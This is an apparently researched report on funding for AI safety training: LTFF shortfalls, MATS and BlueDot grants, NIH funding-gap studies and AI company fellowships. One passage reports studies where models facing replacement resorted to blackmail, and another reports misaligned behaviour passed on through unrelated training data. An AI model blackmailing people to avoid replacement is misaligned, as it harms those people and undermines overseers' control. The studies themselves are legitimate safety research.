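By 13 September the appeal had raised about $1.1 million for the LTFF, or $3.3 million with the match, and Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months. But it could still spend only about $550,000 a month, a little over half its target. The shortfall had fallen from $4.1 million to about $2.9 million, not counting further donations that Zhang thought likely.

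Applicants waited longer than donors did. According to Linch (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, the median reply from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to an applicant took about a month, and the average took two. The funding shortage was partly to blame, because the LTFF was holding some applications until more money came and trying to interest other funders in them. Zhang was also prioritizing fundraising over replying to applicants.

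One person applied at the end of April and emailed twice over the next four months without getting an answer. The LTFF apologized and said it had missed the emails. Another applicant reportedly didn't know that the fund had put any applications on hold. Unlike applicants who are refused, those who hear nothing have to choose between waiting and taking another job without knowing how likely they are to be funded.

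Few of them could turn to Open Philanthropy. An employee there, commenting on Linch's post, estimated that only about 10 percent of the LTFF's better applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. The employee thought Open Philanthropy might fund some of the MATS scholars, but it had no open application for technical safety research and only one person working full time on such grants. An LTFF manager expected most grantees who applied there to wait many months or be told to apply to funders like the LTFF.

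### What happened to the applicants?

Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to the people whose applications the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold or rejected in 2023. The fund was planning to review its past grants, including those for people learning new skills, with outside evaluators, but those reviews would have covered only people who received funding.

The next MATS cohort offers some indirect evidence. To join the program's extension in spring 2024, scholars needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and independent funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. Fifty scholars applied and 36 got in, so most of those who wanted to continue had found funding by April 2024, seven months after the appeal.

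The other 14 could have failed to meet any of the three requirements. MATS doesn't give a breakdown, so at most 28 percent of applicants missed the extension for lack of money. This figure excludes any scholars who didn't apply because they had already failed to get a grant.

MATS's long-term placement rate sets another loose limit on how many people funding gaps pushed out. If the 60 scholars from summer 2023 match its figure of 80 percent for older alumni, about 12 of them were working outside AI safety when MATS counted. Some of those will have left because they disliked the research or weren't good at it. The figure also doesn't show who left for a year and came back.

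Other programs' records are no more precise. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 current fellows and alumni of nine programs, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. It also suggests that about 80 percent stay in the field, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that the true rate is probably lower for some programs, especially short or remote ones.

Clay also found that more than 10 percent of fellows went on to a second fellowship, which he thought inefficient. Some may have needed income until they found a job, and others may have wanted a different mentor or subject. The eventual share is probably higher, because people still in their first fellowship could go on to another.

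Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* profiles Bryce Cai, a former startup founder who used a grant to move into AI safety and now tests AI models for biological risks. He estimated that he would have made the move several months later without it. Cecil Abungu, who is doing a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge, thought that without a grant he would probably have had to take other work to pay for his PhD. Neither expected to leave the field, so the grants mainly saved them time. But a funder's page of past recipients tends to feature people who stayed, and it leaves out anyone who gave up after being refused a grant.

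The LTFF's records could support a much better study. The fund rated applicants on a numerical scale, and its bar for funding moved for reasons unrelated to them. A person whose rating was high enough in early 2022 might have been rejected with the same rating a year later. A study could compare how many people in the funded and rejected groups now work in AI safety. If the groups differed only in when they applied, most of the difference in outcomes would be the effect of the grant. The study would need to account for changes in the job market between the two years, and for the fund's managers, who may have become stricter or more generous with their ratings.

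### Where can a fellow get money in late 2026?

A funding shortage like the one in 2023 would now harm MATS fellows less, because MATS pays for most extensions itself. The LTFF, which had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017, has closed. EA Funds, which ran it, says one reason is that other funders now make many small grants, including grants to people changing careers.

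The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. EA Funds has set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects like those the LTFF used to support, much of it through Lightcone Commons, the new grant process backed by Tallinn and Moskovitz. The LTFF forwarded the applications of those who had agreed to share them, so they didn't have to reapply. It also promised an answer to everyone still waiting.

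The remaining $0.9 million or so went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds expects most grants to be under $150,000, and the fund's starting money would pay for only about seven grants of $150,000. The fund takes applications at any time but hasn't yet committed to a response time, and it has warned that its first few months will be slow. In its announcement, EA Funds argues that people who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure but less useful job. This claim is plausible, but it is part of an appeal for donations, and EA Funds gives no figures to support it.

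BlueDot now provides most of the support that the LTFF used to give people leaving a fellowship. The totals in BlueDot's *Grants* add up to at least $11.9 million across four types of grant, about as much as the LTFF paid out in all of 2022. In *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot promises a decision in about two weeks. Applicants need to show only that the money would improve their career move, for example by letting them start sooner, not that the move would be impossible without it. Anyone who finds a full-time job during the grant returns the unspent money.

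| Source | Amount | Decision | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS extension | $7,680 a month for 6–12 months, plus compute | Extension starts about two weeks after the main program | MATS fellows only; about 80% of applicants get in |
| BlueDot, career transition | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks | Full-time work; rarely pays for degrees |
| BlueDot, rapid grant | Up to $20,000 | – | Most grants are much smaller, averaging about $3,200 |
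| BlueDot, seed grant | $20,000–$200,000 | About 4 weeks | First 6–12 months of a new project or organization |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | No target yet | Early-stage projects |
| Lightcone Commons | – | About 2 months in the first round | A round roughly every 3 months |

Lightcone Commons' schedule is less convenient for individuals. Manifund listed a 23 August deadline for the first round and a 23 October decision date, and Lightcone Commons has since published the results. A fellow who finishes just after a deadline could wait up to three months for the next one and about two more for an answer, while BlueDot could answer them before their last stipend ran out.

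BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries, including India, China and Iran, so a MATS fellow who goes home to Delhi would need another source of funding.

BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD. Coefficient's program paid for graduate study and aimed to decide on applications within six weeks. The two organizations began reviewing the program's applications together in May 2026, and BlueDot took over the program in September. If BlueDot's usual rule now applies to all applicants, the handover has removed a source of PhD funding in the same year that the Future of Life Institute paused its fellowships and the Cooperative AI Foundation stopped paying living stipends. People who need five years of funding may be worse off than before, although those who need six months of pay after a fellowship are probably better off than ever.

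The new arrangement also depends more on one funder. In 2023, MATS could keep running on Open Philanthropy's money while the LTFF was short of funds. Coefficient is now also a major funder of BlueDot, so a cut in its giving could both end a fellow's program and reduce the grants they would turn to next.

### What happens when a grant arrives late?

Biomedical research offers much better evidence, because American universities keep detailed records of whom each grant pays. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked these records to tax and earnings data and followed people whose laboratories had to wait for money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research.

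Tham and colleagues studied the R01, NIH's main grant for research projects. A lab can apply to renew an R01 that is about to expire, but the new money sometimes arrives after the old has run out. They counted a gap of more than 30 days as an interruption and focused on labs with only one R01, which had no other R01 to pay people from during the gap.

The comparison works like this:

1. Take the people in labs with an interruption, and measure how their employment changed from before the old grant expired to afterward.
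2. Do the same for people in labs whose funding continued without a break. Some of them will also leave, because people change jobs all the time.
3. Subtract the second change from the first. What remains is the estimated effect of the interruption.

This method, called difference-in-differences, works even if the two groups differed from the start, as long as they would have changed in the same way without the interruption. The estimate would be biased if, for example, labs with late renewals were already in decline.

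When a lab's funding was interrupted, its people became 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, more likely not to be working in the United States. This implies that the probability rose from about 7.5 percent to about 10.5 percent.

Tham and colleagues then used the 2020 census and publication records to find out where these people had gone. About half seem to have left the United States permanently, and they were 90 percent less likely to publish in any given year. The effects were larger for graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD). People who stayed and worked in the United States earned 20 percent less than those whose funding had continued, and trainees were again among the worst affected.

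These labs had their money delayed rather than refused, which is the most important detail for other fields. A grant paid two months late can do less good than a funder might expect, because it can't bring back a postdoc who has already moved abroad, and the lab has to train someone else.

### Surges, cuts and emergency money

Tham and colleagues also mention an earlier and much larger swing. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled NIH's annual budget from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion, then let it fall behind inflation. Universities had used the extra money to take on more students and postdocs. Many of these trainees were ready to apply for their own grants just as competition increased. NIH funded about 30 percent of applications in 2003 and about 20 percent in 2006.

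The effect on young scientists' careers is harder to isolate than the effect of a late renewal, because the boom and the squeeze reached nearly every lab, leaving few others for comparison. The mechanism is clear enough, though. Training a biomedical scientist takes about ten years, so a university that recruits during a boom can't know how much money there will be when its recruits finish.

MATS had a small version of the same problem in 2023. It had nearly doubled in size in a year, while the fund that was supposed to support its scholars afterward was running out of money. But a program that lasts a few months can correct such a mistake with its next cohort, whereas a university that has admitted too many PhD students deals with the consequences for years.

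NIH funding fell again in 2025. *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that NIH awarded 12,588 new grants that year, compared with an average of 16,099 over the previous decade. NIH awarded 24 percent fewer R01s and funded fewer early-career researchers than in any similar period since 2016. It is too soon to know how many of the people affected will leave science.

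Some universities have asked private donors to help. In spring 2025, the University of Massachusetts set up an emergency matching fund for researchers after the government ended or interrupted their federal grants. According to UMass' *Extension of the Research Continuity Emergency (ResCoE) Matching Fund* (2025), donations allowed the fund to continue until the end of that year.

If a gap of just over 30 days can drive people away, even a few months of emergency pay could greatly help a lab that expects new money soon. It would help less if the lab's grant is gone for good. A fund for people who have lost a grant also can't help a young scientist who never got one, and someone leaving an AI safety fellowship is closer to that position.

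### How much of this applies to AI safety?

The finding about delays probably applies to fellows too, because they have even less protection than postdocs. A postdoc's job continues unless something goes wrong with the funding, while a fellow's pay stops on a fixed date regardless. The LTFF's average wait in 2023 was also two months, nearly twice the minimum that Tham and colleagues counted as an interruption.

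However, an effect of the same size would be almost impossible to notice. Three percentage points of the 60 MATS scholars in summer 2023 is about two people, and a placement rate could easily change by that much for other reasons. The lack of a visible exodus in 2023 is therefore only weak evidence that the shortage did no harm.

The effect in AI safety could also be larger or smaller than in medicine, because fellows have better alternatives. Many can write software or train AI models, and the LTFF commonly offered new grantees about 70 percent of what it thought they could earn in industry. A fellow with savings from a well-paid job can afford to wait a few months, but one who takes such a job during a gap may find it hard to go back to a lower salary and a grant that might not be renewed.

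AI safety also needs a different measure of loss. Tham and colleagues could count people who had stopped working in the United States. But a fellow who leaves Berkeley when the money runs out may continue the same research in London, while one who stays in California and joins an online advertising team has left the field. A count based on tax records would include the first as a loss and miss the second.

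People can leave grant-funded work without leaving AI safety. A fellow who doesn't get a grant and joins a safety team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind is still in the field, and may have better colleagues and far more computing power than an independent researcher. In listing possible reasons not to give to the LTFF, Linch and calebp acknowledged that small grants might keep talented people going from one grant to the next when they could do more good in a company, government or university.

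That argument is weaker for people whose work companies have little reason to pay for, such as research on how governments should regulate those companies. It also doesn't apply to people who can't move to a city where the companies hire. These two groups seem the most likely to leave during a funding shortage, though no one has collected the data to check.

Company jobs may not be available in the next funding shortage. In 2023 the AI companies were growing while the LTFF was short of money, so a fellow without a grant could apply to them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost something like 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter got a 10 percent estimate of the chance of this from Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth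 in AI, as the companies' employees do. In such a crash, grants and company jobs would shrink together, and fellows would have about as few options as the postdocs had.

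## Do fellowships paid for by AI companies make the money steadier?

Company fellowships have made AI safety training larger, but probably not much steadier. Anthropic can easily afford its program and recruits staff from it, so the program would survive a shortage of philanthropic money, but it could end if the company changed its plans. OpenAI's first fellowship for outsiders seems to have ended when the team behind it did. Little company money seems to reach the nonprofit programs, which compete with the companies for applicants.

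### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its fellowship program as a pilot in December 2024. The company planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months from March 2025, mainly mid-career technical people who wanted to move into safety research. In the previous year, its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, many of which led to papers at top venues, and the pilot made such collaborations a regular arrangement.

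The second cohort, in autumn 2025, had 32 fellows, and Anthropic now counts more than 200 since the program began. The company must have taken at least another 150 people in about a year, which is more than MATS's largest cohort. Fellows now stay four months instead of six. In 2026, cohorts started in May, in July and around the end of September, and the next begins in January 2027.

Constellation manages the applications and hosts many of the fellows in Berkeley. Others work in London or remotely. Applicants go through a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a research discussion. Anthropic's mentors then pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor. In March 2026, Anthropic named potential mentors including Jan Leike, Ethan Perez and Nicholas Carlini.

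The safety projects cover several areas:

- Scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check.
- Robustness and control, or keeping a system safe when someone attacks it or when it works against its users.
- Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them.
- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
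- AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

A fellow in the United States gets $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months, and about $15,000 a month for compute. One place costs around $125,000, not counting mentors' time or the office. At these rates, 200 places would cost $25 million.

### Is the acceptance rate really 1.6 percent?

The Anthropic Fellowship accepted at most 1.6 percent of applicants for one cohort, in autumn 2025. Larkin repeats this figure from *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a forum guide that counts 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025), an article about one of the 32, gives the same numbers, though both sources may have got them from Anthropic.

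The 1.6 percent acceptance rate is a poor guide to how selective the program is now. Anthropic would have needed more than 9,000 applications to admit the next 150 fellows at that rate, and it doesn't seem to have published how many it received. GovAI's rate was lower, with more than 200 applicants for every place in 2025.

Many people can't apply for Anthropic's safety fellowship because fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them. MATS does sponsor visas, so a strong applicant in Nairobi still depends on a program that philanthropists pay for.

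### What happens to the fellows afterward?

More than 35 percent of past fellows later joined Anthropic to work full time on AI safety. If that rate holds for all 200 fellows, the program has supplied about 70 employees. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 40 percent had received a full-time offer. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the offer rate for earlier cohorts at 25 to 50 percent. These figures are compatible, because some people turn down offers and the rate probably varies between cohorts.

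The reported share of fellows with papers has fallen from more than 80 percent in March 2026 to more than 65 percent now. The earlier figure counts fellows who "produced papers", while the current one counts those who have published work, which is a stricter test, and recent fellows have had less time to publish. Larger cohorts may also have produced less per person, but two figures with different definitions can't show whether they did.

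### Residencies and OpenAI's fellowship

In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened a second program, for professors, company founders and senior engineers. Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months, and Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. They work on problems outlined by Anthropic's researchers and get a mentor, a compute budget and time for study. They don't need a background in machine learning. Applications closed on 22 November.

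OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot of its own Safety Fellowship on 6 April. Applications closed on 3 May, and the company promised decisions by 25 July for a 14 September start. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work from home or at Constellation, alongside fellows from other programs. They must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, they receive $3,850 a week, the same as Anthropic pays.

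| Program | Dates | Length | Pay | Research resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, safety track | Next cohort January 2027 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month for compute; mostly public models and tools |
| Anthropic Residency | Flexible start | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata | Frontier models and a compute budget |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026–5 February 2027 | 21 weeks | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month in credits; no internal access |

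Google DeepMind doesn't appear to run an equivalent fellowship. The *Roadmap* lists only Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs as safety fellowships from companies trying to build human-level AI. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) includes Google and DeepMind in a wider trend toward funding outside researchers, but that funding can go to academic partnerships as well as fellowships. DeepMind's main contribution to training seems to be its staff, who mentor at MATS and supervise teams at LASR.

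### Can the companies keep paying?

Anthropic can certainly afford to pay for fellowships at present. Fortune reported that the company's securities filing of 2 November 2026 shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the estimated $25 million cost of all 200 places in a little over three hours.

Anthropic also has a reason to continue that a philanthropist doesn't have, because it hires fellows and might well run the program for recruitment alone. If a place costs $125,000 and 35 percent of fellows join the company, it spends about $357,000 per hire, which is close to the bottom of the range it pays a resident for a year. The cost per extra employee is higher, because some of those people would have joined anyway. But the company also gets the fellows' research and four months to see how someone works before it hires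 them.

Anthropic can also find mentors more easily, because it can count mentoring as part of its employees' jobs, while a nonprofit has to persuade busy people to give up their time.

The same filing also contains reasons for caution. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after an operating profit the quarter before, and it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). A more serious concern is its roughly $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If growth stalled, Anthropic would have to find savings in spending it hadn't already committed to, which would include the next cohort of fellows.

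Cutting the fellowship would save very little, so a cash shortage is unlikely to end it. A hiring freeze is more dangerous, because a company that has stopped recruiting gets much less from a cohort. The fellows would also be looking for jobs just when fewer were available.

A company fellow who is paid weekly for four months can't lose much if the funding stops mid-program. The Future Fund's grantees had far more at stake, because they were owed instalments over several years when FTX failed.

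### Will they keep paying for safety?

Anthropic's program began with safety research but has already broadened. The January 2027 notice, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), lists five tracks: safety, security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Work on performance or reinforcement learning can make models safer, but it can also just make them more capable. Anthropic doesn't break down its count of 200 fellows by track, so it is unclear how many were in safety.

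Anthropic's newer *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* post is further from the original purpose. Experts in philosophy, law, economics and similar fields will spend four months testing and improving the Claude models' reasoning in their subjects. AI safety is one of the subjects they might work on. The post pays $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months, about one and a half to two and a half times what a safety fellow gets over the same period.

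A growing fellowship budget at an AI company doesn't necessarily mean growing support for safety training. Anthropic's largest fellowship, announced in *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026), will teach 1,000 people early in their careers to use Claude and place them at American charities for a year. The program is unrelated to safety research, and its initial $150 million would pay for about 1,200 safety fellows. This money may do a lot of good, and there's no sign that Anthropic took it from the safety program.

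### Grants to outside programs

Companies also fund researchers they don't supervise. The clearest cautionary example is *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program that OpenAI announced in 2023 in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

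This was generous and fast. The $75,000 stipend was nearly twice the $40,000 a year that the Future of Life Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation later paid their PhD fellows. But the stipend lasted one year, and in 2024 OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, whose work the grants supported. The company doesn't seem to have offered the grants again, and its next safety fellowship appears to be the one it announced in April 2026, more than two years later. Nothing suggests that OpenAI failed to pay the people it had chosen, but a student who won a fellowship in 2024 had nowhere at OpenAI to apply for a second year.

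The team's closure may not be the whole reason, since OpenAI never promised a second round and one-off grant programs are common. Still, a program that belongs to one team is easy to drop when the company reorganizes, and the people who championed it may leave. Jan Leike and Collin Burns, who both contributed to OpenAI's announcement of the grants, were on Anthropic's list of potential mentors by March 2026. Their ability to train newcomers moved with them, which helped the field but not anyone relying on OpenAI.

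According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, OpenAI announced its new fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. The article may have influenced the timing of the announcement, but it didn't cause the program, because OpenAI couldn't have arranged a partner, an office and a calendar in a few hours. If OpenAI is funding the fellowship partly to protect its reputation, its support for trainees could weaken once the criticism dies down.

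Other company grants go mainly to research projects. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies to set up the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, chose projects from more than 100 proposals in one round, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI has also given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British government program that supports research. Together with the Fast Grants, these come to about $27.5 million, including the philanthropists' share. Coefficient Giving committed almost 13 times as much in August 2026 alone.

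Very little of this money seems to have reached the main training programs. In 2025 MATS received only about $880,000 from donors other than Coefficient and Good Ventures, and $289,000 of that came from SFF. Even if AI companies gave all the rest, they paid MATS less than $600,000, about the cost of 14 extra fellows. The staff time they donate is probably worth more.

### Donations by staff

Employees' own donations could eventually be the largest of the three sources, and they are also the most exposed to the stock market. Anthropic's benefits include optional equity donation matching, in which the company adds to the shares an employee gives to charity.

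Suppose an employee gives a charity shares worth $1 million and the company matches them one for one. The charity now has $2 million in shares. If the price falls by 80 percent before the charity can sell them, they are worth $400,000. The match doubles the gift but doesn't protect it from a fall in the share price, because the company's half loses value as fast as the employee's. An employee who has lost most of their wealth may also give less the following year.

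Once a charity has sold the shares, their price no longer affects it, so the timing of when staff can sell matters a lot. Donors and programs are therefore watching the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. A successful listing would turn shares into cash that a fund could spend over many years, including bad ones. If a listing failed, programs that had expanded in anticipation would have no money to pay for the extra places.

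Staff donations have an advantage over a company's own program because employees can disagree with their employer, and with one another, about what to support. A training program funded by a thousand donors with separate opinions would depend less on any one grantmaker's preferences, even if all of the donors' money came from the same two companies. No one knows whether employees will give to training at all, since people who work on AI models may prefer to fund research or malaria nets.

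### Do the companies take people from nonprofit programs?

They pay much better. The table converts each program's stipend to a weekly rate.

| Program | Weekly pay | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, United States | $3,850 | No |
| Astra, Berkeley | About $1,940 | No |
| MATS | $1,250–$1,600 | Yes, with meals |
| Anthropic, London | £2,310 | No |
| LASR Labs, London | About £1,150 | No |
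| GovAI, London | £1,000 | No |

Astra's fellows and the companies' fellows can work in the same Berkeley building, where some earn twice as much as others. Larkin lists the MATS stipend at $1,250 a week, while the $19,200 that MATS offers for summer 2027 comes to $1,600 a week. MATS also houses and feeds its fellows, which narrows the gap with company fellows' pay. If housing and food are worth $1,000 a week, a MATS fellow on the lower stipend gets about 58 percent as much as a company fellow, and one on the higher stipend gets about two-thirds as much.

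Timing could make the competition harder on the nonprofits. MATS planned to make its offers for January 2027 by mid-November. Anthropic accepted applications for a January start until 18 October. It reviews them as they arrive, but if its last applicants waited about ten weeks, as MATS's do, they would hear in late December. Someone who had accepted a MATS place could then leave for Anthropic a few weeks before MATS began on 19 January, when most people on the reserve list would have other plans.

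There is no sign yet that this has done much damage. Applications to MATS rose by 70 percent from its winter 2026 cohort to the next, while Anthropic's program was growing quickly. Mentors also gave the winter 2026 fellows, who started a few months after Anthropic's second cohort, the highest average rating MATS has published. These figures can't show who turned MATS down, but they make a large loss of talent look unlikely, at least until early 2026.

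Company fellowships may also compete with independent programs for mentors. MATS advertised mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for its autumn 2026 cohort, so the companies' own fellowships haven't stopped their staff from mentoring there. MATS also had far more mentors in summer 2026 than a year earlier. But a researcher with time for two fellows might now take one from MATS and one from Anthropic, and the researcher's employer can ask before MATS does. Comparing how many fellows each company mentor took before and after 2025 would test this.

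Senior people face a sharper choice between higher pay and a longer post. MATS and Anthropic both recruited for residencies in autumn 2026, with deadlines three weeks apart. The lowest salary at Anthropic is $65,000 a year above the highest at MATS, but an Anthropic resident can stay for only six months, while a MATS resident can stay for up to two years. A professor who would have to give up a secure job might reasonably prefer the longer post at lower pay, especially if they have their own research agenda.

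Company programs also relieve the nonprofits of some costs. If MATS had trained those 200 Anthropic fellows at Kidd's figure of $40,800 each, its donors would have paid about $8 million. But the companies don't pay for the earlier training. The *Roadmap* advises beginners to take an introductory course, then ARENA, then several part-time projects at places like AI Safety Camp before trying for a full-time fellowship. It suggests, on anecdotal evidence, that the typical person who gets into one already has a first-author paper at a leading conference or something equivalent, though Anthropic says it doesn't require papers. If the *Roadmap* is right, philanthropists' money and research leads' unpaid work prepare people whom the companies then hire.

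### Should safety researchers work there at all?

Some people in the field think a fellowship that leads to a job at an AI company does harm, however steady its funding. AI Safety Camp lists the jobs its alumni have taken and adds, "We consider positions at OpenAI to be net negative." Its organizers are also seriously concerned about jobs at the other companies building advanced AI. Remmelt Ellen told a hesitant donor that alumni at OpenAI and DeepMind were "a reason not to donate to us."

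Ellen argues that safety researchers at an AI company develop techniques that make its models behave better, which makes them easier to sell. The researchers' public confidence also reassures people who might otherwise demand limits on development. The company can then build a dangerous system that looks safe, and has less reason to build only safe ones. Ellen calls this safety-washing. On this view, a fellowship whose sponsor hires 35 percent of its participants makes the problem worse every few months.

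Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a related appeal to staff on 8 October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A fellow who spends four months with a mentor and then joins a university isn't in the same position as staff. Anthropic's safety fellows aren't officially its employees, but the company looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there, so some may soon become employees.

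The usual defense is that the companies will build these systems anyway, and that people who work with them can make them safer. Accepting it depends mostly on believing that the technical problem can be solved in time and that a company would carry on at about the same speed without its safety staff. Ellen doubts that the technical problem can be solved at all. And if the safety staff's work lets the company go faster, or keeps regulators away, even good research could leave everyone worse off. A fellowship's placement figures can't confirm either belief.

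Defenders also cite access to company systems, though ordinary safety fellows get little of it. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's have no access to internal systems. A MATS fellow with a good compute budget could run many of the same experiments. Company fellows do get regular time with people who have inside knowledge of the newest models. Access is better at the senior level, where Anthropic's residents work with frontier models and its conceptual reasoning fellows get internal evaluation tools as well.

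### Are fellows free to choose and publish?

The published work is the strongest evidence in the companies' favor. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated workplaces where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, some models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, a result unflattering to the industry. Other fellows found that a model can pass on a preference or misaligned behavior through seemingly unrelated training data, which is called subliminal learning. Fellows have also released tools that outsiders can use, including Petri, for auditing models, and software for tracing a model's internal steps.

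Some of the research is directly useful to the company. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the protections on its more dangerous models. Millions of people now benefit from this safeguard, as supporters can point out, but it also helped the company release a more powerful product, which is presumably how Ellen would see it.

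Publication rates can't show whether a company suppresses research. If 65 percent of fellows have published, the other 35 percent may have had projects that failed, are still under way, or produced something the company preferred to keep private. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published figures on papers it delayed or refused. A fellow who hopes for a job at the company might also avoid subjects that would embarrass it, without being asked.

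The limits on what fellows can study are easier to see. Anthropic's fellows choose among ideas that its researchers propose, within the company's research priorities. OpenAI gives its fellows a broad list of topics that includes ethics, privacy, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Neither company invites projects on slowing or stopping AI development. AI Safety Camp hosted about five such projects in each of 2024 and 2025. A field that relied on company fellowships would probably train many people to test models but very few to argue against building new ones.

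A company can reduce this problem by giving money without choosing who gets it. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project works this way, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The UK AI Security Institute oversees the selection, and OpenAI has said its money will increase the number of projects without influencing which ones are chosen. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the project's £27 million, and the first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. No AI company seems to have paid for a training program on the same terms.

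## Should funders keep a training program alive through lean years?

A funder has good reason to keep funding a cheap program through a lean year or two if it would want that program once money returned. That reason weakens quickly as the lean period gets longer, and it mostly disappears if newcomers could train just as well elsewhere. It does not apply to a program the funder thinks is weak.

### The camp's argument

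In its appeal for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp argued that donors had reason to contribute even if they thought the field had enough newcomers. The organizers conceded that many other programs now existed, and that the field was mainly short of money for salaries and of people to manage organizations. But they said institutions were becoming aware of the risks of AI and might suddenly create many more jobs, which the camp could help fill if it still existed. If its organizers had left by then, other people would have to rebuild it, which the organizers thought would cost more than keeping it going.

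On this view, the donor pays a small sum now for the chance to use the camp later. That is worthwhile if

n × k < p × (R + L)

Here n is the number of lean years, k is the yearly cost of keeping the camp alive, and p is the chance that people in the field will want it again. R is the cost of rebuilding it, and L is the value of the training lost during the rebuilding.

The camp's price list gives k for only one year, because both the $15,000 and the $40,000 levels relied on the camp's $21,000 of savings. The organizers could spend those savings only once, so two lean years would cost donors $51,000 at the lower level and $101,000 at the higher one, rather than $30,000 and $80,000.

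The other values have to be assumptions:

- Rebuilding costs $42,000, which would pay two new organizers $7,000 a month each for three months.
- The field loses one edition with 125 participants. Four percent of them, half the rate that Holton and Yagudin measured, would have become researchers and wouldn't otherwise have entered the field. That is five people.
- Each new researcher is worth $53,000, roughly what the LTFF paid to support someone for a year of training. L is therefore $265,000.

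The table shows how likely a donor must think it is that the field will want the camp again.

| Assumptions | Lower level ($15,000 in the first year) | Higher level ($40,000 in the first year) |
|---|---|---|
| As above, two lean years | 17% | 33% |
| Rebuilding costs twice as much | 15% | 29% |
| Rebuilding costs nothing | 19% | 38% |
| Three lean years | 28% | 53% |
| One researcher lost instead of five | 54% | Never worthwhile |
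| No researchers lost | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

Whether funders should keep a program alive depends mostly on how many researchers the field would otherwise lose, and little on the cost of restarting, which the organizers stressed. The estimate of five researchers is probably too high, because Holton studied editions of the camp from a time when newcomers had fewer alternatives. Someone who can't join the camp today might join one of SPAR's projects instead.

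The test also assumes that the camp is certain to close without the donation and to survive with it. But the camp had survived every earlier shortage, and organizers can leave for reasons other than money, as Linsefors did. If a donation raised the camp's chance of survival from 50 to 90 percent, the 17 percent in the first row would become 42 percent.

The higher funding level raises a further difficulty because it pays for a full edition every year. On the same assumptions, each edition would cost $61,000 and produce five new researchers, worth $265,000. A funder who believed that should pay for the edition whatever happened later. Keeping the camp alive gives the funder an additional reason to pay only if training is worth little now but would be worth a lot in a few years.

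That could well be true in a funding shortage, when a funder may be unable to employ the people it trains, as Holton warned. Such a funder should prefer the lower level, which keeps the organizers available and supports ten projects without training many people for jobs that don't exist yet.

The wait was short because SFF offered the camp a much larger grant later that year, and AI safety funding then surged. But one good outcome can't show that the odds were good when donors had to decide, and other programs also expanded to meet the new demand.

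### The case for letting programs end

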